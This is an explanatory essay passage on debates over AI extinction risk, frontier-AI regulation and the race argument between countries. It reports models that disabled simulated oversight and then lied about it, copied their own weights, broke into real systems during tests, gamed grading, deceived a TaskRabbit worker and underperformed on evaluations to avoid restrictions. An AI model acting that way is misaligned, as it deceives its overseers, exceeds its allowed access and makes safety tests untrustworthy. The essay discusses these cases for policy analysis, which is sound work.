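Other critics thought that talk of extinction was itself harmful. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru objected to warnings about rogue AI from people who had put billions of dollars into building it. In *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in Scientific American, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna listed the harms they wanted regulators to study: wrongful arrests, growing surveillance, defamation, deepfake pornography, and discrimination in housing and criminal justice. Gebru and Bender had made much the same complaint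 about the pause letter in March. Ng worried about a different harm, reporting that some high school students were apprehensive about AI because they had heard it might end humanity.

Jan Brauner, an author of the October paper, and Alan Chan replied in TIME that present and future harms have common causes, such as the pressure to release systems before checking them properly. Microsoft had rushed out its Bing chatbot, which then threatened and insulted users, and the Dutch tax administration had replaced human judgement with AI in the name of efficiency. Brauner and Chan argued that rules making companies test their systems and answer for the results would help with both kinds of harm. The October paper also describes the choice as "not a question of either/or".

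The reply works for shared remedies such as testing and liability, but less well for money and political attention, which are limited. A programme to keep models from designing pathogens does not help someone arrested because of a faulty face match. Gebru, Bender and Hanna gave a good reason to spend more on existing harms, but they would need a separate argument to show that the larger danger was imaginary.

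### How likely did experts think it was?

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of researchers who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues. Invitations went to 18,459 working email addresses with an offer of $50, and 2,778 people (15%) responded. The invitation described the subject only vaguely, so that people with strong views about risk would not be more likely to respond. Grace and colleagues looked for response bias and found none large enough to change the results much, but they could not rule it out because 85% of those invited did not respond.

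Each participant saw only some of the questions. Four of them asked about the worst outcomes.

| What the question asked for | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI is "extremely bad", for example human extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
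| Chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes that outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Chance that future AI advances cause that outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, put the chance at 10% or more. Still, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

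The answers also conflict. Extinction from losing control of AI cannot be more likely than extinction from AI overall, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause it. Yet people asked about loss of control gave higher figures than people asked the general question. Naming a cause may have made extinction easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues mention a much larger effect in another study, where college graduates gave estimates nearly a million times apart depending on whether they had first seen the odds of other unlikely events.

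Wording mattered even more for dates. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but it didn't give the same chance for every occupation until 2116. Respondents also forecast earlier dates when asked to name a year for a given probability than when asked to name a probability for a given year.

The forecasts had also shifted quickly. Grace and colleagues report that in the 2022 survey, the forecast date for machines that could do every task was 2060. That date then moved 13 years closer in little more than a year, after moving by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Forecasts that change this much from one survey to the next are a weak guide to when such machines will arrive.

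The survey is therefore better evidence about attitudes than about the true probability. It shows that more than a fringe of AI researchers took extinction seriously, but not that they agreed on what to do. About 70% wanted society to give more priority to safety research. Asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower and 38% chose faster. More respondents worried about nearer dangers: 86% thought that AI-driven false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% said the same of AI that helps dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses.

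The participants at Bletchley Park a few weeks later were also cautious. In the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of summaries from the chairs of the discussions, the roundtable on misuse concluded that the latest models made attacks "slightly easier" for less sophisticated actors and that the risk would grow. The roundtable on loss of control agreed that "current models do not present an existential risk". Its members thought it unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that would substantially evade human control, but saw too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future models. Ng had complained about this kind of reasoning, in which a danger stays on the agenda because nobody can disprove it. The participants used the uncertainty to justify more research and to suggest that stronger restrictions might be suitable, but they did not treat it as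 proof of danger.

### The evidence of 2025 and 2026

Misuse is the easiest danger to check against events. In the 2026 safety report, Bengio and colleagues found that criminals and state-linked groups were actively using general-purpose AI in cyberattacks. In one competition, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. It is still uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more. The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. This does not show that a novice could succeed, since an attacker would still have to obtain materials and do the laboratory work. But it does mean that LeCun's January 2024 reassurance, which was only about the systems of that time, no longer covers the newest models.

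AI agents have improved quickly. According to Bengio and colleagues, by the end of 2025 they could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from tasks of less than ten minutes a year earlier. A year later, they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. LeCun may still be right that language models are missing something essential about the physical world, but his claim that they cannot plan beyond their training now looks much too strong.

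The evidence on control is harder to interpret. Bengio and colleagues ask whether a system can undermine human control, whether it tends to do so, and whether the people who deploy it give it the opportunity. In laboratory tests, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. In one study, a model copied files presented as its own weights to a new server. These experiments show that such behaviour is possible, but they provide much less evidence of how often it would occur without prompting, because the researchers created the conditions for it. Bengio and colleagues judged, on evidence up to December 2025, that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control.

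Unlike these staged cases, the incidents of summer 2026 involved real outside systems. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into such systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged their behaviour misaligned because they discounted signs that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

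None of this comes close to loss of control in the report's strict sense. The models in the four cases also showed no desire to dominate, which fits LeCun's view. But they did real harm while pursuing a task someone had given them, the kind of failure described in the October paper. A simple human mistake also contributed by giving the models access they should not have had.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, draws a far more alarming conclusion from how models learn. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, Forbes Australia reported. He fears that training rewards models for high scores instead of real help, and that they are learning to game the grading. There is good evidence for this first part of his argument. Bengio and colleagues report early signs that more capable systems are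 more likely to exploit mistakes in the feedback they get. But they found too little evidence to say whether today's tendencies would develop into attempts to take power, and Christiano's claim that they could rests on his judgement about systems that do not yet exist.

### Where the critics stand now

Narayanan developed his objection into a general view of the technology in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written with the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and argue that its effects may be very large but will take decades, because organisations change slowly. They expect people to keep control of AI through familiar means such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access. They would rather make society resilient to accidents and misuse than try to keep the technology in a few hands.

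Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for risks that depend on wide use, such as the gradual handover of important decisions. Slow adoption gives less protection against failures during development. In the 2026 incidents, for example, AI systems broke into outside systems while the companies were still testing what the models could do. The remedies Narayanan and Kapoor favour would still have helped, since better limits on access could have prevented the break-ins.

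They have also moved closer to their opponents. In November 2025 they published a joint essay with forecasters who expect superhuman AI soon. Both sides agreed that nobody has solved the problem of aligning AI, and that a strong form of general AI would not be a normal technology if it arrived in the near future. They still disagree, mainly about how soon that could happen. Kapoor helped write the 2026 safety report and Narayanan was one of its senior advisers, although neither role implies endorsement of the whole report.

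LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds "world models", systems that learn how the physical world works. He is staking his career on the claim that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. Ng began 2026 by proposing a stricter test for artificial general intelligence, which he hoped would deflate exaggerated claims. To pass, a machine would have to do several days of a skilled person's work at a computer. Bender, according to the Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026), remains more concerned with immediate risks and does not accept that "AI" refers to a coherent set of technologies. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) takes a middle position, arguing that extreme risks are possible but that researchers with limited resources should deal with more urgent harms first.

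Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now regularly recognise when they are being evaluated, which is the most awkward finding for regulators since 2023. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. A regulator who approves a model based on its test results therefore has much less assurance that it will behave the same way in use than one who approves a car based on a crash test.

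## Containing risk within one country: tests, thresholds and licences

Most of the companies able to train a frontier model in 2023 had their offices, staff and data centres under US jurisdiction, so one or two governments could regulate nearly all frontier development without waiting for a treaty. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) saw the United States and the United Kingdom as natural leaders and expected allies to build an international regime around them later.

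The plan assumed that highly capable models would continue to need large amounts of money and computing power. If millions of people could build such models, the authors wrote, governments might do better to regulate how people use them and defend against dangerous uses.

### From a test to a decision

A government can hold back dangerous models only if it can recognise them. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed two kinds of test. Capability tests measure how much harm a model could do if someone misused it or if it pursued harmful goals of its own. Alignment tests check whether it tends to pursue such goals. The paper listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyberattack, deception, help with weapons, and "self-proliferation", which means breaking out of a computer system, earning money and running more copies of itself.

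Some of these tests already existed. Google DeepMind had a game called "Make-me-say", in which a model must lead an unsuspecting person to say a particular word. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, ARC Evals, now the non-profit METR, tested whether the model could spread on its own. During the testing, GPT-4 wrote deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs.

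The two papers together describe a procedure that starts before the model exists:

1. The developer tests earlier and smaller models and forecasts what the planned one will be able to do.
2. It repeats the tests during training. If the results are worrying, it pauses, changes the training method or settles for a weaker model.
3. Its own staff and outside experts test the finished model and compare the results with a threshold fixed beforehand.
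4. If the model crosses the threshold, the developer adds safeguards or withholds it.
5. After release, the developer watches how people use the model, tests it again and withdraws it if necessary.

Fixing the threshold beforehand matters because a company that has just spent tens of millions of dollars on a training run has a strong reason to read an ambiguous result favourably. Shevlane and colleagues suggested, as a cautious rule of thumb, treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that its goals are bad. Their examples of extreme harm were tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

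Anderljung and colleagues matched four possible findings to rules for release.

| Finding | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers school-level biology questions | No extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but real uncertainty | An assistant that summarises research as well as a person but has no new ideas | Close monitoring for perhaps a year, and limits on who may receive the weights |
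| Severe risks alongside safe uses | An assistant that helps to design vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would evade them | Identity checks on customers, limits on fine-tuning, bans on some uses |
| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reliably prevent | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | No release, protection against theft, possibly deletion |

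A government could let companies certify themselves, give an authority the power to fine those that break the rules, or require a licence. A licence to release a model would resemble the approval of a new drug. Anderljung and colleagues thought a licence to develop one might be necessary too, because thieves can steal a model before its release and because companies use new models internally. They noted that the United States already requires special certificates for experimental aircraft and registration for people who handle certain pathogens. But they considered licences justified only for the riskiest activities, and thought requiring them for the models of 2023 could be excessive.

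### The first instruments and what became of them

The White House began with promises from seven companies, including Suleyman's Inflection AI. On 21 July 2023 they agreed to test new models before release, partly with outside experts, and to protect unreleased model weights. The promises covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and others already available, and set no penalty for breaking them. The companies intended to keep them until regulation on the same subjects came into force, and Congress has not yet passed any.

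Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published that September, came much closer to the researchers' procedure. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its models at the time at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook, or if it showed an early ability to act autonomously. Anthropic promised to test for this at least every three months and after every fourfold rise in effective compute, a measure that also accounts for better algorithms. The company would pause if a model reached level 3 before the safeguards were ready.

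Anthropic first applied the level 3 safeguards in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help people to make biological weapons. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to pause even if other developers did not. It argued that if careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace. A company can make this kind of change whenever it likes, which is the main weakness of a policy it has written for itself.

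President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 gave a compute threshold legal force. Anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planned to, had to tell the government about the training, the ownership and protection of the weights, and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The order gave officials no power to refuse permission.

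President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Grok-3, the first model in Epoch AI's data to exceed the order's 10^26 threshold, came out the following month.

The EU chose a threshold ten times lower. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may apply the same duties to models below the threshold. These duties began in August 2025, and the Act's timetable let the Commission start fining developers a year later. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about twice as many operations as the EU threshold but only a fifth as many as the American one.

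With no federal rule in place, American states wrote their own. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, returned to the 10^26 threshold. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, and they must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers. In effect, California made scaling policies compulsory and enforceable, but it left their content largely to the companies and gave no official the power to stop a release. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, expects California's choices in applying the law to matter around the world.

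New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it covers large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report critical incidents, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law takes effect the same day and will also require annual independent audits from 2028, which no other state had required, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

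### What a passed test is worth

All these rules rely on tests, and a test can miss a danger. Shevlane and colleagues foresaw that a model might recognise an evaluation and behave well only during it, and researchers now have evidence that models often recognise evaluations. Abilities can also stay hidden by accident. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step greatly improved its performance, so even a test run in good faith at its launch would have underrated it.

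Developers can also train a model to pass the tests. Shevlane and colleagues compared this to Volkswagen, whose cars met emissions limits in the laboratory but exceeded them on the road. The same problem could arise unintentionally if test questions ended up in the training data. They suggested keeping some tests secret, examining how a model works internally as well as what it does, and widening access gradually as evidence of safety builds up.

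These precautions help, but passing a test still does not prove that a model is safe, because a better prompt might have drawn out a dangerous ability. If a model walks a tester through making a weapon, however, the tester knows that it is dangerous. Tests are therefore a much better reason for withholding a model than for approving one. Anthropic took this into account when it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4. This approach will also restrict some harmless models, and their number will grow as models get close to the threshold and testers find it harder to rule out danger.

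### Who does the testing

In 2023 developers did most of the testing themselves. Shevlane and colleagues thought internal testing was essential, because a developer's staff know the model's design and have fuller access to it. But a developer loses revenue if its model fails a test, so the researchers also wanted governments to require outside audits, although they admitted that few organisations could carry them out.

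Governments could do the testing, as several agreed to at Bletchley, but only if they have enough skilled staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for compulsory tests by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline the developer could go ahead. An understaffed agency would then delay models without checking them properly. The institute notes that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster than building an industry of private assessors.

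In autumn 2026 companies also tried having outside assessors work inside their laboratories. Anthropic wrote in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it planned to give assessors access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, so that they could verify safety practices and report incidents. In October it gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can remove confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication.

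METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows both the value and the limits of this access. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to tell readers whether those conclusions depended on anything Anthropic had removed. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

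That is a legitimate concern. Shevlane and colleagues had warned that sharing test results could lead rivals to rush their own models out. But readers must still rely on METR's judgement, as investors rely on an auditor's opinion without seeing every invoice. The law requires financial audits and punishes false ones, whereas a company that invites assessors in voluntarily can stop inviting them.

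### Licences and incumbents

Ng's complaint that large companies wanted licences in order to hold back competitors combines two problems. A regulator may come to serve the companies it oversees, which economists call regulatory capture, and the cost of compliance may keep newcomers out even if the regulator is honest.

Anderljung and colleagues conceded both points. They warned that regulators would depend on companies for expertise, that licensing could concentrate power in licensed companies, and that governments could abuse their control over the technology. Three of the paper's six main authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, so critics could see the same dependence on companies in the proposal itself. The paper's remedies included independent experts, a waiting period before regulators could take industry jobs, and subsidies to help smaller companies comply.

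A high compute threshold protects small companies from the cost of compliance better than a subsidy does. At GPT-4's cost per operation, a training run of 10^26 operations would require about $190 million in hardware and energy, and a company that can spend that much can also afford a risk assessment. A small company that adapts someone else's model would stay well below the threshold. The threshold does less to prevent regulatory capture, since a regulator that oversees only five companies will hear from them constantly.

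The accusation returned in 2026, when Anthropic became the most prominent advocate of regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that commercial incentives can start a race to the bottom. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he doubted that the industry should police itself. Taken at face value, his argument supports government regulation, but it also gives legislators a reason to have someone other than the market leader draft it.

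### Where to put the threshold

Anderljung and colleagues had suggested 10^26 operations as one possible threshold three months before Biden's order used the same number. They liked it because a developer can work out before training whether a model will exceed it, and because more compute generally brings more capability. Its main defect, as they noted, is that better algorithms steadily make models below the threshold more capable. One remedy they suggested was a formula to lower the threshold automatically over time. Neither the American order nor the EU Act adopted such a formula, although the Commission can change the European number.

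In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. A rule that applied only above that number would have excluded some of the most capable models in the world. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that relying on this threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside regulation. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers since June.

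David Sacks, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, objected when a draft bill by Anthropic with that threshold reached Congress in October. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that he thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He also argued that leading models take about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

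Anthropic's disclosure, published four days after Sacks made that argument, is evidence against his figure for at least one leading developer. His worry about small companies is better founded. At GPT-4's cost per operation, 10^25 operations would cost about $19 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford, and the price falls as chips improve. A threshold low enough to cover efficient models would therefore also cover companies far from the frontier.

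New York largely solves this by adding a second condition, which exempts developers with less than $500 million in revenue. A low compute threshold would therefore not burden a start-up there, but the exemption would also cover a small company that builds something dangerous. McCandlish also expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believed the company trained its models more efficiently. If he is right, a lower threshold would be a poor way for Anthropic to protect itself from competition.

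In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed basing limits on pretraining loss instead of compute. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before fine-tuning. Laboratories would commit not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but objected that pretraining loss does not measure the effects of later training, in which models learn by trial and error to solve problems and write code.

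That later stage now greatly affects what a model can do. Radar Digital reported that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss alone could encourage developers to do more of the later training, which brings its own risks. Anthropic proposed testing finished models and also measuring how well they can evade monitoring and how much of the work of building new AI they do themselves.

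Testing a model comes closer to measuring its danger than calculating its compute does, but the tests come after training, whereas a developer can calculate compute before training begins. The most practical design uses a low compute threshold to determine which developers must test their models, and the test results to determine what happens next. Some harmless models will be tested unnecessarily, but this is a much smaller burden than unnecessary licences.

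### Amodei's outline for a federal law

Amodei argued in June 2026 that legislation was moving far too slowly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he noted that AI models had gone within four years from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted compulsory tests for cyber and biological risks, loss of control and automated research, a requirement that went beyond Trump's executive order on AI.

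Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a federal law that November. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes them in detail:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or started using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine every frontier model, and the government could block its release, its training or its internal use.
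- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded assessors.
- A "speed limit" would prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement. One option is a waiting period before a much stronger model could help to build the next.
- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The power to block training and internal use goes well beyond the state laws and Biden's order. It amounts to the development licence that Anderljung and colleagues had reserved for the highest risks, except that a company could proceed unless the government objected. It also covers the risk of a company losing control of a system it hasn't released, which a rule about releases would miss.

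Anthropic's draft bill in October would have allowed officials to block a model that threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). That is far below the tens of thousands of deaths that Shevlane and colleagues had in mind. But the standard of proof may matter more than the size of the harm. If officials had to show that such harm was likely, they would often be unable to act, because tests rarely establish how likely a disaster is.

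The draft also disappointed people who wanted stronger rules. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said it left out some of what the company wanted, partly because the newest ideas were not yet ready to be written as legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a company circulating a bill tells Congress what it is asking for, and that Anthropic had started from a compromise he would reject.

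Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's November essay met a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". Its prospects depend mostly on the new Congress, where Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that he expected the Trump administration to veto whatever they passed, but Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought Republicans might now be willing to cooperate on safety.

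Anthropic has voluntarily adopted parts of the outline, including a 14-day wait before a new model may work on improving its successors. Amodei does not think this is enough. He wrote that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public, which is the best argument for a law that binds every company in the country.

### How far national rules reach

The same argument applies to companies abroad, over which a national government has much less power. American officials could inspect an American laboratory before a training run and forbid it to use a dangerous model internally. They can usually regulate a foreign developer only when it seeks American customers, after it has built the model.

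Anderljung and colleagues argued that companies would gain little by moving abroad to escape regulation if the rules applied to any model that people in the country could use, because they would still need to comply to reach customers there. The EU regulates American developers this way, and its market is large enough that most of them would rather comply than withdraw. Such rules protect Europeans from a dangerous model that a company runs on its own servers. They protect much less against a model whose weights anyone can download, and not at all against a foreign laboratory that loses control of a model it has never offered for sale.

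Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with measures to slow China down. He wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from Chinese companies, block their remote access to data centres, protect model weights from theft, and crack down on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. These measures would give American developers time to be careful, but only while Chinese developers stayed behind, and they would not make Chinese laboratories test their models.

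## Would rivals hold back? The race argument

If the race argument is right, containment fails even when everybody would have preferred it, because each party does better by racing.

People made the race argument about companies as well as states. When Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in February 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge he wanted people to know "that we made them dance", meaning Google. A national law can end a race between companies like these, but no such law binds both the United States and China, so the argument is much harder to answer for states.

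### Motives, beliefs and facts

The race argument depends on assumptions about motives, beliefs and facts. Each side must care more about being ahead than about both being safe. Each must also expect the other to race and think the danger small enough to accept. Finally, the rival must be close enough to overtake, being ahead must bring a large advantage, and caution must slow a side enough to lose that advantage.

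One of these claims can be true without the other. A six-month American pause would do the United States little harm if China were five years behind, however hostile the Chinese government was, or if China were one month behind but had no wish to overtake.

States have got such judgements wrong in both directions. Many of the scientists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb did so because they feared that Germany would build one first. By the end of 1944 an Allied intelligence mission had found that the German programme was nowhere near a weapon. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American project when he learned this, but almost all his colleagues stayed and the work continued.

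The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly expanded its own programme, although the United States had renounced such weapons in 1969. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme who later emigrated, recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed, wrongly, that the Americans were cheating too.

### A two-player example

Suppose two countries, A and B, each choose whether to hold back or race. The numbers below, invented for illustration, measure how good each outcome is for each country, with A's result first.

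| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If country B holds back, country A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back doesn't help, because each country does better by breaking it.

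Now suppose that racing, whether by one country or both, ends in disaster with probability d, and that a disaster is worth 0 to both. A lone racer then expects 4(1 − d). If B holds back, A has no reason to race once this is at most the 3 it would get by also holding back, which happens when d is at least 1/4. Mutual restraint is then stable, but so is mutual racing, because a country in a two-sided race expects 1 − d and would get 0 if it alone dropped out.

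Belief in the risk therefore changes the kind of problem the countries face. At a 10% risk, each country races even if it is certain the other will not. At 50%, it races only if it thinks the other probably will. Both would now choose mutual restraint, but each needs assurance that the other will hold back. Jean-Jacques Rousseau described a similar problem in which hunters can catch a deer if they all stay at their posts, but each will chase a passing hare if he doubts that the others will stay.

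The example also shows how confident a country must be that its rival will hold back before it has reason to do the same. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, A's expected payoff is 3p if it holds back and (1 − d)(1 + 3p) if it races. Holding back is at least as good for A as racing when p is at least (1 − d)/(3d).

| Risk of disaster from racing (d) | Value of racing alone | Confidence in the rival needed to hold back |
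|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6 | No level is enough |
| 25% | 3.0 | 100% |
| 40% | 2.4 | 50% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 33% |

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026), former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues that restraint makes sense for one side only if it is confident enough that the other is constrained too. She does not think this requires trust. Cheating only has to be easy enough to detect, and have severe enough consequences, that complying becomes the better choice. She would have the two countries agree in advance on warning signs, such as a sharp rise in the share of AI research done by AI, and on which development steps would then slow or stop.

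Her proposal assumes that both governments already fear the disaster, but restraint fails if even one of them is doubtful. If government A puts the risk at 5% and government B puts it at 50%, A will race, and B, knowing this, will race too.

Much also depends on how bad the disaster is. The example treats extinction as no worse than losing, which few people believe. If a disaster were worth −16 instead of 0, mutual restraint would be stable at a risk of 5% or more. The median estimate for such a disaster in the survey by Grace and colleagues was also 5%, though the survey did not ask specifically about racing. Even so, mutual racing would remain stable, because in the example a country that drops out alone does not reduce the danger.

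The most questionable number is the 0 for the country left behind. Suppose losing to a careful rival were worth 2, more than the 1 each country gets when both race. A country that put the risk at a quarter or more would then hold back whatever the other did. The race argument is stronger the closer people think losing is to ruin, and it is quite weak if they think losing only means buying software from abroad.

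Katja Grace, who led the survey, argued in *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, an essay for TIME in May 2023, that the comparison with an arms race is misleading because somebody can win an ordinary arms race, whereas the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. She compared developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. They could all get there by walking carefully, but each is tempted to sprint in case somebody else does.

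### Racing to the precipice

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman worked out a fuller model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In it, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

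A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. A team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

In the simplest case, every team knows every other team's capability. Suppose the leader chooses a safety level of s and is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. To win, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to s − Δ. It will do so if it prefers that to letting the leader win, which is the case when s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or s > Δ/e. The leader can therefore stay ahead only with a safety level of Δ/e or lower. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (e = 1), it chooses 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity is only 0.4, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.5.

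Enmity and a smaller lead therefore make the race more dangerous. Adding teams tends to shrink the lead. When μ is 1, the average gap between the best two teams is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. A larger μ makes the race safer because skill then counts for more than risk-taking and the leader is further ahead.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised to find that information can also increase the danger. In their model, with two teams, complete enmity and μ at 1, teams that know nothing about capabilities, not even their own, each choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both teams know both teams' capabilities, a leader with a rival just behind will cut precautions almost to nothing. The average safety level falls to a third, and the chance of disaster rises to 67%.

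The information in the model is about how capable each team is, so this result is not an argument against inspecting safety precautions. Teams in the model cannot promise a level of safety or prove that they are keeping to it. An inspector who confirmed that a rival was taking precautions would make such an agreement possible. The result does suggest some caution about talks in which each side mostly learns how close the other is to building advanced AI.

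In the model, there is only one race with one winner, and safety work always slows developers down. These assumptions don't fit the years since 2023 very well. OpenAI's lead with GPT-4 lasted about a year, and losing it did not put the company out of the race. Some safety work also helps sell chatbots by making them better at following instructions. But people who take the model seriously can reply that the final stretch of the race is still to come, when AI systems do most of the work of building their successors and a small lead might grow very quickly.

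### Was China racing in 2023?

In June 2023 Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* that the greatest risk of AI was a Chinese victory. He believed that the Chinese Communist Party saw AI as a tool for controlling China's population and meant to spread that use around the world. He proposed Ronald Reagan's Cold War strategy, "We win, they lose," and argued that American companies should build AI as fast as they could.

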